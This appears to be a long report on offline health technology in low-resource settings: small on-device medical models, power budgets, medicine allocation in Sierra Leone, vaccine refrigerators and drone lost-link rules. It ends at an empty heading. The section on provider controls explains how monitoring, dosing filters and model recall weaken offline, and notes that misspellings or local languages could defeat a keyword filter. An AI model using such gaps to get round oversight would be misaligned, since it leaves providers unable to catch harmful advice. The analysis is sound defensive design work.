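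Cloud models aren't always faster. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,000 medical exam questions. The most accurate, the full DeepSeek-R1, got 89.5% right but took a median of 26.5 seconds and often failed to connect on the first try. Still, AI Consult's replies in Nairobi averaged under three seconds. Five checks at 40 seconds each would take more than three minutes of a ten-minute visit. Current phones therefore suit a nurse who stops to ask a question better than a program that checks every field.

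### What a small model gives up

Ren tested models of different sizes on 312 primary-care cases written by Kenyan nurses. Each case came with a list of facts that a good answer should include. The models had no guidelines to consult, and another AI model judged their answers.

| Parameters | Key facts included | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 27% | 26% |
| 4 billion, as in MAM-AI | 33% | 16% |
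| About 30 billion | Up to 47% | 6–9% |
| 125 to 397 billion | 42–44% | No higher than at 30 billion |

A clinic that moves from a 30-billion-parameter model to one that fits on a tablet therefore gets roughly twice as many harmful answers. MAM-AI stores each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, but this compression isn't the reason, since the same model did about equally well at 16 bits. The lack of improvement above 30 billion parameters is less certain, because the largest models in the comparison were from an older generation.

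Two models of the same size can also differ a lot. When both were given the same instructions and guideline passages, the judge marked 11 of the 312 answers from Gemma 3n, an older Google model, as dangerous, but only one from Gemma 4. A second AI model agreed about roughly ten of Gemma 3n's 11 answers but disagreed about Gemma 4's. For example, Gemma 3n recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom the drug can cause brain damage. Ren chose Gemma 4 for MAM-AI even though Gemma 3n's answers included more of the key facts. Clinicians have not yet reviewed any of these judgements.

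HelpMum's results look much better. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 answers from Gemma 4 E2B, the 2-billion-parameter model in the table above. This is probably because the questions were different. HelpMum's assistant explains pregnancy and vaccination and tells people when to seek care, whereas the Kenyan cases are about how to treat a patient. Small models seem much better suited to the first task. The human raters may also have been more lenient than Ren's AI judge.

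Crane AI Labs reached a similar conclusion about its own models. *v2.1 instruct medgemma bf16* documents a model closely related to the one Crane uses in production. Crane removed treatment and dosing from the training data because a model of this size confused drug names. The documented model passed only five of Crane's 12 release tests. It scored 4.38 out of 5 on diagnosis but 1.11 on special populations, which include children, pregnant women and people with HIV. Caring for these patients is much of a rural Ugandan clinic's work.

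In *MedGemma on HealthBench*, Luginbuhl (2026) found that MedGemma gave accurate but incomplete answers and did not detect when it needed more information. A remote doctor might ask for a child's weight before answering. An offline app can compensate with a form that requires the nurse to enter the patient's weight, age and pregnancy status before the model runs.

A clinic may be unable to run an open-weight model on its own device. The strongest such models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Ren's largest, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion, would need about 200 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, 25 times as much as the phones in Luweero have. In practice, running it requires a server with several data-centre graphics processors. Frehywot and Vovides (2026), in *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, point out that such processors need continuous high-wattage power, which is rare in health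 facilities in poorer countries.

Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 as a model for "servers or offline devices" (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). One version is for phones, tablets and laptops. The other has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each word fragment it produces (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). Google designed this larger version for hospital servers, but at 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 13 GB, so a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory could hold it. It should also run at roughly the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model. Such a computer could serve every phone on the clinic's Wi-Fi and, if Ren's results carry over, halve the rate of harmful answers. However, every phone would lose the model whenever that computer or the Wi-Fi failed.

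### Memory and electricity

Memory is the first obstacle. Google reports that most health workers' own phones in the Luweero study had too little to run the model, so a programme has to buy phones as well as software. Smaller models may not solve this. Ren calculates from published specifications that Gemma 4 E2B needs a device with at least 4 GB of memory. When Okenla and colleagues tried it on a simulated 4 GB phone, the operating system shut the model down before it finished loading. A real phone might do better, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the 4 GB figure without testing the model on one.

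Electricity is the second obstacle, and here the evidence is thin. None of the four projects seems to have published a measurement of power draw, and Ren lists battery drain among the things still to measure. A rough budget is easy to work out, though. Suppose a small desktop computer draws 20 W while idle and 120 W while answering, and staff ask it for 40 one-minute answers in an eight-hour day:

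- Answering: 40 minutes at 120 W uses 80 Wh.
- Waiting: 7 hours 20 minutes at 20 W uses 147 Wh.
- Total: 227 Wh.

A 500 Wh battery would last about two such days, or somewhat less after inverter losses. The computer uses almost two thirds of the energy while waiting for questions. If it slept at 2 W instead, the day's total would fall to 95 Wh and the battery would last five days. If someone forgot to switch the computer off at night, the extra 16 hours would use 320 Wh and the battery would be flat before the next evening.

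Heavier use changes the result. Walusimbi and colleagues say that one clinical officer in Soroti, eastern Uganda, may see 80 to 120 patients a day. If the same computer ran all three of Aletheia's stages for 100 patients, at 46 seconds per stage, it would spend almost four hours generating answers and use about 540 Wh. Aletheia's test laptop took 79 seconds per stage using all eight of its processor's threads, the obvious setting, but only 46 seconds using four. At equal power draw, using four threads saves about 40% of the energy per answer.

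Phones need far less energy. If a phone draws 8 W while answering, which is a guess, 40 answers of 40 seconds each use about 3.6 Wh, roughly a fifth of a typical phone battery. A clinic with very little power is better off with a phone, provided a model that fits on a phone is good enough for the task. For comparison, a 10 W router that connects a clinic to a cloud model uses 80 Wh in eight hours.

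### What happens to the provider's controls

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can monitor how customers use it, filter questions and answers on its servers, fix faults without anyone at the clinic doing anything, suspend a user, and withdraw the model altogether. Moving the model to the clinic affects each of these differently:

| Provider's control | On an offline device |
|---|---|
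| Live monitoring of use | Vanishes, but stored logs can reach the provider when the device synchronises |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer can copy them to the device, where they stay at the version last installed |
| Silent fixes | Wait until the device synchronises or someone brings an update |
| Suspension of a user | Vanishes until the next contact, unless the app has its own lock |
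| Withdrawal of a model | Vanishes until the next contact, unless permission to run the model expires |

Filters lose the least when the model runs on the clinic's own device. Walusimbi and colleagues enforce Aletheia's limits on dosing advice with ordinary program code. Before the model starts, the code scans what the clinician has typed and refuses if it finds both a sign of a request and a sign of a hazard, such as a question about a child's dose. In a test with 21 prompts, it correctly refused nine and correctly let twelve through. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. A filter that misses a quarter of dangerous requests would still catch nine in a row about 7% of the time. Misspellings and local languages could also defeat the filter. Crane instead trained its model to refuse dosing questions. That may cope better with unusual wording, but the developer has to retest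 it after every change to the model, whereas Aletheia's filter stays the same whichever model is used.

Monitoring loses more, because its value comes from combining data from many clinics. Suppose a model confuses two drugs once in every 2,000 answers. A clinic that asks for 40 answers a day would see the mistake about once in 50 days and might well attribute it to chance. A provider watching 500 such clinics would see it ten times a day. When the devices are offline, the provider can see the pattern only as the logs arrive, so its order to stop using the model also comes later.

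Synchronised logs can restore part of this. HelpMum's app saves conversations and technical records until it can send them, and Okenla and colleagues found that 46 of 47 checks confirmed a successful transfer. Aletheia never opens a connection after installation, so its developers can't learn of a mistake unless someone tells them. They chose this design partly to protect patients' privacy, and partly because a clinic without dependable internet "cannot depend on a mechanism that presupposes it".

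A system can need fixes even when the model itself is sound. Ren found that the test tablet's graphics chip produced an endless row of asterisks once a conversation passed about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. A limit of 4,096 tokens now prevents this. If the fault had turned up after release, a cloud provider could have corrected it for everyone the same day, while an offline tablet would have kept failing on long conversations. But a model that never changes is easier to test. A clinic that has checked one version against its own cases knows it will still be using that version next month, which cloud customers often don't know.

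The device also needs maintenance. In *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems on a hospital's own premises can be less secure than cloud systems, and that they need regular updates and on-site technical support. Few rural clinics have a technician, so updates may depend on whoever visits from the district office.

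### When a provider has to withdraw a model

A cloud model can be withdrawn quickly and completely, which is an advantage only when there is a good reason to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. There is no sign that any clinic was relying on either model. A clinic that was would have lost its tool for 19 days, even with reliable power and a second internet connection.

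Such a withdrawal is a common-cause failure for every customer. The command to stop can also be unsafe whether or not it arrives. If the model gives dangerous doses, a clinic that never receives the command goes on harming patients. The command can also leave patients without treatment they need if the model is sound and the clinic has nothing else. A clinic that uses a cloud model can guard against this loss of treatment by arranging in advance to switch to another company's model, as Penda's design allows.

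No order, wise or not, can reach an offline copy of the model. Even after the connection returns, a recall works only if the app checks for one. The open-weight file contains no such check, so anyone who has it can run it in another program. Recall therefore depends on the app and its users' cooperation. That may be enough for a clinic that wants to avoid hurting patients, but it would not stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

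### Permission that expires

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses a similar problem for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. Before the server changes a file, it must make sure that no computer will go on using the old copy, but some computers may be unreachable. The paper's solution is to let each computer use its copy only for a fixed time. The server sends the computers it can reach a request to give up their copies, and waits for the other computers' permissions to expire. It can then safely change the file, because no computer is still using the old copy, even if some never replied.

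The same idea works for a model on a clinic's phone. Each time the phone contacts the server, it receives permission to run its current version for another N days. If the developer recalls that version, online phones stop running it at once, and offline phones stop N days after their last contact. With N = 14, a recalled version can run for at most 14 more days at any site, and usually fewer, because most offline phones will already have used some of their 14 days.

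The drawback is that a long outage disables a tool that still works. Waterloo, the health centre in Sierra Leone that lost power for about five weeks, would have had no tool for the last three, assuming its internet link was also down. A limit controlled by the developer also means that the developer's problems can disable the clinic's tool. If a government stopped a developer from renewing permissions for 19 days, as Anthropic had to stop offering its models, the tool on every phone with N = 14 would stop working by the fourteenth day. The clinics would then lose much of the independence they gained by running the model themselves.

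A short calculation shows what N depends on. Let λ be the chance per day that the developer recalls the version, b the benefit of a day's use of a sound version, and h the harm from a day's use of a recalled one. After N days without contact, the chance that a recall has gone out is about λN. Using the tool for another day does more good than harm as long as b(1 − λN) is greater than hλN, so the best limit is:

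N = b / (λ(b + h))

Suppose a developer recalls a version once every two years on average, so that λ is 1/730. A 14-day limit is then right if a recalled version does about 51 times as much harm per day as a sound one does good. If the ratio is only nine, the limit should be 73 days. The length of outages affects how often the limit takes effect, but it isn't in the formula because the limit depends only on whether the tool is still expected to do more good than harm on a given day.

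Nobody knows b or h well for any of these tools, but the formula helps decide who should choose N. A developer can estimate λ but may want a short limit to reduce its legal risk, and it isn't harmed when a clinic has no tool. The clinic has the opposite incentive and may not know how serious a fault could be. A health ministry or its medicines regulator is responsible for both kinds of harm, so it seems the best choice, with advice from the developer and clinicians. It could also run the server that renews permissions, so that a company's bankruptcy or a foreign export rule would not disable the tools in the country's clinics.

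The ministry can set different time limits for different functions. Dosing advice could expire after a week or two, because an error in it can kill quickly. Explanations of symptoms could run for months, and stored guideline pages could stay readable indefinitely with their date at the top. It isn't clear that remote clinics need shorter limits. They have fewer people who could catch a mistake, which raises h, but they also have less help without the tool, which raises b.

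Renewal doesn't require the internet. MAM-AI's users can install it from a USB stick or memory card, and a supervisor on a monthly visit could renew permission the same way. Where there is voice coverage but no data, a short code sent by text message or read out over the phone would also work. Recalls can be sent in these ways too, and a message as short as "stop using version 3" can also be announced on the radio. If staff can reliably get such messages, they go far fewer days without contact, and a long outage is less likely to leave them without the tool.

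Expiry depends on the device's clock, which can be wrong. Gray and Cheriton noted that a computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a copy after its permission has ended. A phone that restarts with last year's date can make the same error, and one that jumps ahead to next year locks its user out too early. The app can prevent the first error by storing the latest date the clock has shown and never counting from an earlier one. For the second, staff need a way to correct the date with a supervisor's help. The app could also warn staff several days before expiry and let them finish with their current patient if it comes mid-case.

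### From the full model to paper

When permission expires or the battery runs low, the clinic needs a fallback. A common proposal is to switch from a full model to a light one, and then to paper. Chartlite, a prototype clinic app, uses a cloud model to analyse a whole recorded consultation when there is a connection, and switches to dictation on the device when the connection drops. This fallback changes the tool's function as well as its performance. A clinician who expects an analysis may need a moment to notice that the app is now only taking dictation.

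The light model is the weakest part of this plan. Okenla and colleagues compared Gemma 4 E2B with the smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B, which used less than half the memory and replied about twice as fast. In conversations of several turns, an AI judge scored Gemma 3.89 out of 4 and Qwen 2.18 for retaining earlier facts. If a woman mentions early on that she is 34 weeks pregnant and later reports a headache, a model that doesn't retain the pregnancy could treat a warning sign of dangerously high blood pressure as an ordinary headache. Qwen was also too slow on weak phones. It loaded on the simulated 4 GB phone but failed to finish its first full answer within ten minutes.

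A better middle stage may be to show the nurse passages from the guidelines instead of a generated answer. MAM-AI already searches 87 guideline documents stored on the tablet before its model composes an answer. The search takes about 1.7 seconds, and for roughly 70% of test questions at least one of the top three passages was complete and specific. Showing only the passages would use far less battery than generating a 43-second answer. It would also lose little accuracy, because giving the passages to the small model didn't improve its answers on average and slightly reduced the number of key facts they included. The nurse would have to read more and would sometimes see an irrelevant page, such as the student exercise that appeared among the top results in one of Ren's examples.

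*A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* describes a stricter version for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. The system answers clinical questions by quoting expert-approved text word for word and uses a language model only for small talk. This prevents invented medical facts, but the system can still choose the wrong approved answer. A clinic would also need approved text for far more than two procedures.

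The clinic also needs to prepare paper materials. Crane's model refuses dosing questions and refers staff to their facility's copy of the Uganda Clinical Guidelines, which is safe only if the facility has an up-to-date copy. The clinic also needs printed dose tables, blank forms and a rule about who enters the completed forms into the record afterwards.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence with clinic staff. Crane tested a full model offline. Okenla and colleagues tested two models separately and checked whether records synchronised after an outage, but they did not test switching from one model to the other during a case. MAM-AI switches to the main processor when the graphics chip fails, but Ren has not tried this on the cheaper phones where it is most likely to happen. A clinic could run a first test in an afternoon with invented patients. Someone would force the app into each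 fallback stage without warning, and an observer would record how long staff took to notice, whether they re-entered the facts the next stage needed, and whether they could find the paper dose table.

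## Allocating medicines from late and missing reports

The tools described so far advise on one patient at a time. A clinic also depends on planners in the capital, who decide months ahead how much of each medicine to send it. An outage of a few hours hardly affects these decisions, because the planners can wait a day and try again. The danger is that their information may be months old or missing.

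Sierra Leone has used machine learning to allocate medicines since 2023. Its Free Health Care Initiative gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. The National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them quarterly, and the latest nationwide distribution began in November 2026 (Kamuskay, 2026, *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines*). The agency used to divide the stock with an Excel tool that forecast demand by averaging the last three months' use. About 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled, even in quarters when the country had enough stock in total, because some clinics had a surplus while others ran out.

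### How the system forecasts demand and divides the stock

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement, which they built with the agency, in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*. It forecasts with a random forest, an established method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a frontier model, and the server costs $30 a month. Old data is a problem for any model, however capable.

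The random forest predicts each facility's need for each product from the facility's recent use of it, the facility's type and location, the month, and use elsewhere in the country. For the pilot in June 2023, each pairing of a facility with a product had at most 37 monthly figures, the last from January. That is too few to forecast each pairing separately, so one model learns from all of them. If clinics with good records use more malaria drugs in the rainy season, the model can predict the same for a clinic with few records.

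Poorer districts tend to have the worst records, which could lead the model to underestimate their needs. Chung and colleagues therefore used census data, satellite images and travel times to estimate how many women and children each facility serves. They added artificial training examples based on these estimates, which pull the forecast towards them where real data are scarce. They also gave more weight in training to facilities likely to run short, because misjudging demand by 50 packs can leave such a facility without stock but does no harm at a clinic with a year's supply.

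A second program then divides the national stock. For each product it looks for the amounts that minimise expected unmet demand:

E[ Σ max(Dₙ − aₙ − sₙ, 0) ]

Here Dₙ is the demand at facility n, aₙ the amount to send and sₙ the stock already there. The amounts sent can't total more than the country has. Because demand is uncertain, the program draws many possible values from the forecast and finds the allocation with the smallest average shortage. If all the forecasts are equally uncertain, each facility that needs stock gets its expected demand minus both its current stock and an equal share of any national shortfall.

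On historical data, the system cut unmet demand by 98% compared with the Excel tool, but by only 27% compared with allocating stock by population. The population method needs no reports from clinics, so it looks like a good fallback for a quarter when few reports arrive, and much better than averaging whatever recent figures are on file.

### What the facilities report

Each month, facilities record how much of each product they used, their opening and closing balances, and any time without stock. These figures go into DHIS2, a health database that Sierra Leone adopted in 2019 and nearly every African country uses. Warehouse staff in Freetown count the central stock by hand and enter the counts in a separate program, mSupply. Different government bodies run the two systems, and the records in them sometimes don't match.

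*Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024) reports that about 40% of the monthly facility figures were missing. Before the pilot, almost every facility had figures for oral rehydration salts and zinc, but almost none had them for prednisolone, a steroid. Some of these gaps may only mean that small clinics don't stock the product. Bastani and colleagues attribute the missing data mainly to manual entry and low use of digital systems. A failed connection makes this worse, as at the Ethiopian facility whose staff had to carry their monthly report to the town health office.

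The figures that do arrive need checking. Chung and colleagues discarded records in which the closing balance didn't follow from the opening balance, deliveries and use. They also discarded records containing only zeros, which were probably default values that nobody had changed.

The design lacks feedback on unmet demand. When a clinic runs out of a medicine, nobody records the patients who leave without it, so use looks low just when need is greatest. Suppose a clinic dispensed 300 packs in six months but had no stock for three of those months. Dividing 300 by six gives 50 packs a month, and a planner who relied on that figure would send too little again. Dividing by the three months with stock gives 100. The Sierra Leone system excludes months with a stockout from the demand data it learns from.

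Bastani and colleagues report that, even before machine learning was introduced, requests took so long to collect that the agency sometimes worked from the previous quarter's. Delivery to all districts then takes almost another month, and longer in the flood season.

### What the pilot found

The government chose five of the country's 16 districts at random for the pilot. Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities there with 746 elsewhere. They couldn't observe unmet demand, so they measured how much medicine patients received. Their main method weights the other facilities to match the pilot districts' trend before the change, then compares the two groups afterward.

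| Comparison | Change in medicines used |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Simple before-and-after comparison with other districts | +21% |
| Facilities within 15 km of a district border | +21% |
| Products the system allocated, against products it did not | +18% |
| Main method, with missing figures filled in three ways | +15% to +27% |
| Hospitals and larger health centres only | +36% |
| Small health posts only | +10%, not statistically significant |
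| Facilities that had run out of something before | +32% |

The agreement between methods is reassuring, but the main estimate's standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the government randomised five districts rather than 312 individual facilities, and facilities in one district share a pharmacist and a delivery schedule. The agency also set the other districts' supplies first and gave the pilot districts what was left, so a large remainder that quarter could be mistaken for better allocation.

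The number of stockouts fell by 4.6%, which could be chance. Chung and colleagues chose not to minimise this number, because a program could do that by leaving a few big hospitals short to keep many small posts supplied. The weak result for small posts may have little to do with medicines. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* describes small clinics that were often unreliable or closed, so patients went to larger ones.

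The government extended the system nationwide from the third quarter of 2023 and now owns it. The system supports decisions on more than 70 products, up from 36 in the pilot, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics with Low-Cost AI*.

### A correct calculation from an old count

Suppose a clinic uses 100 packs of a medicine a month, and an allocation program tops it up to 200 packs at each monthly review. The latest count on file, now two months old, is 250 packs, so the program sends nothing. The clinic actually has 50 packs left, enough for two weeks. If reports stay two months late, the count on file at the next review will be 150, and the program will send 50 packs to a clinic that has had none for two weeks.

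In STPA terms, the controller doesn't give a needed command because its process model is out of date. The program has no bug, and a better forecast of demand wouldn't help. Apart from whatever delayed the report, everyone in the system has done their job.

The more sophisticated method used in Sierra Leone would have the same problem if it received the same count. For example, two clinics might each need 300 packs for the quarter and have 50 on the shelf, while the agency has 400 to send. With correct counts, both get 200 and end up 50 short. If the first clinic's count is the old 250, the program calculates that it needs only 50 more. It sends 100 packs there and 300 to the second clinic. The first clinic runs out halfway through the quarter, 150 packs short, while the second has 50 left over. The total shortage rises from 100 packs to 150, all of it at the clinic whose report was late.

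If the count is dated, part of the problem is easy to fix: the program can subtract two months' expected use from 250 and get 50. This removes most of the error in this example, but the estimate is only as good as the forecast and doesn't account for a theft, a flood or a delivery that never came.

A person can also catch the mistake. District pharmacists in Sierra Leone can override the system, and Chung and colleagues mention data lags as one reason to do so. In the pilot, though, the average difference between recommended and actual allocations ranged from zero in Tonkolili to 11% in Pujehun. The researchers attributed the larger differences mainly to logistics and communication problems, not to pharmacists correcting bad advice. A pilot district had about 60 facilities and 36 products, so its pharmacist would have had to check more than 2,000 quantities every quarter, which nobody can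 do carefully. It would be more realistic to flag the few dozen large changes based on the oldest counts and have someone phone those clinics.

### Reserve stock in place of information

Even a dated count leaves some uncertainty, because use varies. Planners cover it with safety stock, a reserve on top of expected demand. If monthly use has a standard deviation of σ and each month is independent of the others, the variances add up, so the standard deviation over L months is σ√L. The reserve is:

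safety stock = zσ√L

The factor z sets how often the reserve should be enough, and a value of 1.65 corresponds to about 95% of the time. L is the period the reserve must cover, from the last stock count to the next delivery that could correct a mistake, so it includes the age of the data as well as the transport time.

With σ = 30 packs and L = 2 months, the clinic needs a reserve of 70 packs. Another two months of data delay raises it to 99. In the Sierra Leone pilot, the training data ended in January 2023, the last deliveries arrived at the end of July, and those supplies had to last about three months. If the stock counts were as old as the training data, L was about nine months.

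| Period to cover | Reserve if months are independent | Reserve if every month errs in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70 packs | 99 packs |
| 4 months | 99 packs | 198 packs |
| 9 months | 149 packs | 446 packs |

The right-hand column matters in an outbreak, when one month of unusually high use tends to follow another. Late data then require a much larger reserve than the usual formula suggests. The formula also assumes that the program has already subtracted expected use since the last count. A program that treats the old count of 250 as current overestimates stock by 200 packs, and a reserve of 99 won't cover that error.

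Reserve stock helps clinics cope with late reports, and it doesn't depend on power or an internet connection. A clinic with 99 spare packs can manage with reports that arrive two months later. Suppose 1,000 clinics each hold 29 extra packs of 36 products at $1 a pack. The extra stock costs about $1 million to buy, and if a tenth expires each year, replacing it costs about $100,000 annually. A $5 monthly phone data bundle for every clinic would cost $60,000 a year. These prices are invented, but a ministry could repeat the calculation with real ones before choosing between stock and connectivity.

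Expiry is worst for products that clinics seldom use. Facilities in Sierra Leone dispensed an average of 1.5 salbutamol inhalers a month, and the median was zero. If a clinic's monthly use has a standard deviation of three inhalers, covering four months requires about ten spare inhalers, more than six months' supply. For products used by the hundred, a month's reserve turns over quickly as long as staff use the oldest packs first.

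Sierra Leone's more basic problem is that it often has no spare stock to hold. Donors provide 70% to 80% of these medicines, and for some products the amount varies from quarter to quarter by as much as the average quarterly amount. The government skipped the allocation in the fourth quarter of 2023 because too little had arrived. When the national supply is short, holding a reserve for one clinic leaves less for another, and only better information can reduce the total shortage.

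Clinics can hold less reserve stock in total if they share it. A hundred clinics that each keep 70 packs in reserve need 7,000 packs, but a single shared store needs only 700 if demand varies independently between clinics. However, a clinic can use the shared store only if it can send a request and get a delivery before its own shelf is empty, so sharing makes it depend on a link again. A store in the district town is a reasonable compromise, since a motorcycle can carry both the request and the medicine. A drone could deliver faster where the roads are bad.

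### If a language-model agent placed the orders

Suppose the agency replaced this system with an agent, a language model that can read messages, run programs and place orders by itself. The count of 250 would still be out of date, and an agent that treated it as current would make the same mistake as the simple program.

The agent's advantage is that it could look for better information. It might notice that a report is old, message the nurse to ask for a new count, or read a note about a washed-out bridge that the database has no column for. This would matter most for clinics with poor records. But it requires a working connection, so the agent would get the least help from the clinics whose data are oldest. It would also need a rule for what to do when it hears nothing from a clinic. The safest is probably to use the population-based amount and mark the order as unconfirmed.

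An agent that can order at any time could also duplicate its own orders. Suppose deliveries take four weeks to reach the clinic with 50 packs and a target of 200. If the agent checks the shelf every week and ignores outstanding orders, it orders 150 packs, then 175, then 200 twice. The clinic receives 725 packs, more than seven months' supply, which other clinics needed. Subtracting outstanding orders prevents this, provided somebody records them promptly. Sierra Leone's quarterly cycle makes such duplication unlikely because it allows so few orders.

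The program that divides the stock in the present system also cannot allocate more than exists, but a language model doing the arithmetic without running code might. It would be better to have the agent gather and query the reports and leave the dividing to the existing program, with ordinary code refusing any order above a fixed size. If the agent placed orders directly, the district pharmacist would no longer see them first. That review may catch few mistakes today, but the pharmacist is the person most likely to know that a clinic has run out.

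### Refrigerators that need neither a link nor steady power

Vaccines are harder to hold in reserve because they have to stay between 2°C and 8°C. A common modern approach is a refrigerator whose compressor freezes a lining of water or a similar material while it has power. When the power fails, the lining absorbs heat as it melts. A kilogram of melting ice absorbs 334 kilojoules, so if heat leaks in at 20 watts, ten kilograms last about 46 hours.

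The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) calls this period the holdover time in its specification for refrigerators on unreliable mains power. In the test, every point in the vaccine compartment must stay between 2°C and 8°C with the power disconnected, at the highest outside temperature for which the refrigerator is rated. WHO designed the category for places with up to 20 hours of electricity a day, and some models need only four. Those places might include Bonthe Government Hospital, which had power for less than six hours a day.

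One mains-powered vaccine refrigerator holds its temperature for 39 hours and 13 minutes without power in a 43°C room, according to B Medical Systems' *Multimode Vaccine Refrigerator or Vaccine/Water-Pack Freezer* (2026). That is longer than nearly all of the outages in the field data, but most of the monitored refrigerators in Kenya and Nigeria had at least one outage of more than two days. The refrigerator stays cold longer in a cooler room. If two long outages come close together, it stays cold for less time in the second, because its lining needs hours of power to refreeze.

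Solar refrigerators don't use the grid. Their panels drive the compressor directly, with no battery to wear out, and ice keeps them cold overnight. WHO (2020) has a separate specification for them and measures their autonomy, the time they keep vaccines within the required temperature range when there is little sun. A 110-litre model from Dulas (2021) has an autonomy of 78 hours and cost €4,125 with its solar power system, at 2018 prices for large orders. A five-week grid failure like the one at Waterloo wouldn't affect it, but the vaccines might get too warm during four days of heavy cloud.

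Ice is also a hazard because freezing ruins some vaccines. WHO grades refrigerators by how much work staff must do to prevent freezing. Grade A refrigerators require no action from staff, while lower grades rely on steps such as keeping vials in baskets away from the walls. Grade A seems worth paying for in a busy clinic with changing staff.

Remote temperature monitoring is an alternative or a supplement. Gavi's *Cold chain equipment technology guide* covers recorders that keep 30 days of readings in the clinic and devices that send readings elsewhere. Gavi is an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries. A remote alarm helps only if the message gets out and someone can bring ice, start a generator or move the vaccines in time.

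If the device sends its warning when the temperature passes 8°C, the refrigerator with 39 hours of holdover sends nothing for the first 39 hours of a power cut. By then the vaccines are already too warm, and the phone mast's batteries may have been flat for a day. The device should instead report the loss of power within minutes, while the mast is still working, so that someone has most of the 39 hours to act.

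But Nigerian facilities average two outages a day, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that rang for each one. Instead, the server could start a timer when it receives a report that the power has failed, and alert a person only if no report of its return arrives within eight hours. This still works if the link fails in the meantime, because the alert doesn't depend on receiving another message. Some of these alerts will be false because the power has returned but the link hasn't, and a phone call or a visit will identify them.

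Readings that arrive too late to save any vaccines can still be useful. A ministry with a year of refrigerator power records can see which clinics regularly go more than 39 hours without power and send solar refrigerators there first.

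## Delivery drones that lose contact

Hospitals can share one reserve of blood or medicine if deliveries from it are fast enough. In Rwanda and Ghana, the US company Zipline makes such deliveries with small autonomous aircraft that fly far beyond their pilots' sight. Unlike a robotaxi, an aircraft that loses contact in flight can't stop and wait for remote approval, so the operator has to decide before take-off what it will do if that happens.

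The software that flies these aircraft follows a planned route, checks the aircraft's equipment and chooses among a few responses. It isn't a frontier language model, but a language model on a clinic's phone can lose contact with its supervisor, much as a drone can with its pilot, so parts of aviation's approach could apply there too.

### A normal flight

ITU's *How medical delivery drones are improving lives in Rwanda*, first published in IEEE Spectrum in 2019, describes a typical delivery. A hospital orders blood by phone or WhatsApp. Staff at the drone company Zipline's base load the blood into a drone and launch it with a catapult. The drone follows a predetermined flight plan at about 120 metres, drops the package by parachute and flies back to base, where a cable catches a hook below its tail. It reports its position over the mobile network. Zipline and the Rwandan aviation authority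 can redirect it at any time, but staff mostly forget about it until it returns.

The aircraft weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kg), carries about four pounds (1.8 kg) and has an emergency parachute, according to the *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In the control structure, the aviation authority is at the top, followed by Zipline's flight operator and then the flight software. Losing the link cuts off both levels above the software, which can keep steering because the route and the sensors it needs are on board.

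### From a dropped signal to a lost link

Sierra Leone has new rules on this link, in force since 26 November 2026. They don't govern Zipline's flights in Rwanda or Ghana, but they adopt a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) sets out roughly this sequence ("C2" stands for command and control):

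1. Before the flight, the operator checks that the link covers the planned route and any emergency route. The pilot also learns of planned link outages.
2. During the flight, monitors on the aircraft and at the pilot's station check that each end is both sending and receiving. They alert the pilot to an interruption, and also to a failure of the monitoring system itself.
3. An interruption starts a timer. If the link recovers before the timer runs out, the flight returns to normal.
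4. If the timer runs out, the system or the pilot declares the link lost.
5. When the link comes back, the pilot gets a signal, but the flight returns to normal only after the pilot takes an action to confirm it.
6. The log records when and where the loss happened and, if possible, why.

Checking the link in both directions catches one that sends data but receives none, which could look healthy on a clinic's tablet. The pilot's confirmation in step 5 gives someone a chance to cancel an old command before it takes effect, which nobody did in the bomb-bay door case.

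The rules set no number of seconds for the timer, which has to suit the airspace. Zipline doesn't seem to have published its own figure. A rough calculation shows what the choice involves. The ITU article gives 45 minutes for an 80 km flight, or about 1.8 km a minute. Suppose a flight has ten brief dropouts that average ten seconds each, with exponentially distributed lengths:

| Timer | Distance flown before the timer runs out | Flights that declare the link lost |
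|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.9 km | 40% |
| 1 minute | 1.8 km | 2.5% |
| 2 minutes | 3.6 km | 0.006% |

A two-minute timer almost eliminates false alarms but adds 2.7 km of unsupervised flight. That extra distance may be acceptable over farmland but too far near an airport, so a timer that changes along the route would make sense.

Aviation authorities and hospital staff, as well as the pilot, need to know when a drone loses contact. Israel Bimpe, then on Zipline's operations team, wrote that aviation authorities can monitor the company's flights in real time, so they could see an aircraft's position stop updating. Hospital staff normally get a text about five minutes before a delivery. If that text depends on the aircraft's reported position, losing the link stops the text, and the blood may land with nobody waiting. A phone call from the base to the hospital would solve this.

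### What the aircraft may do alone

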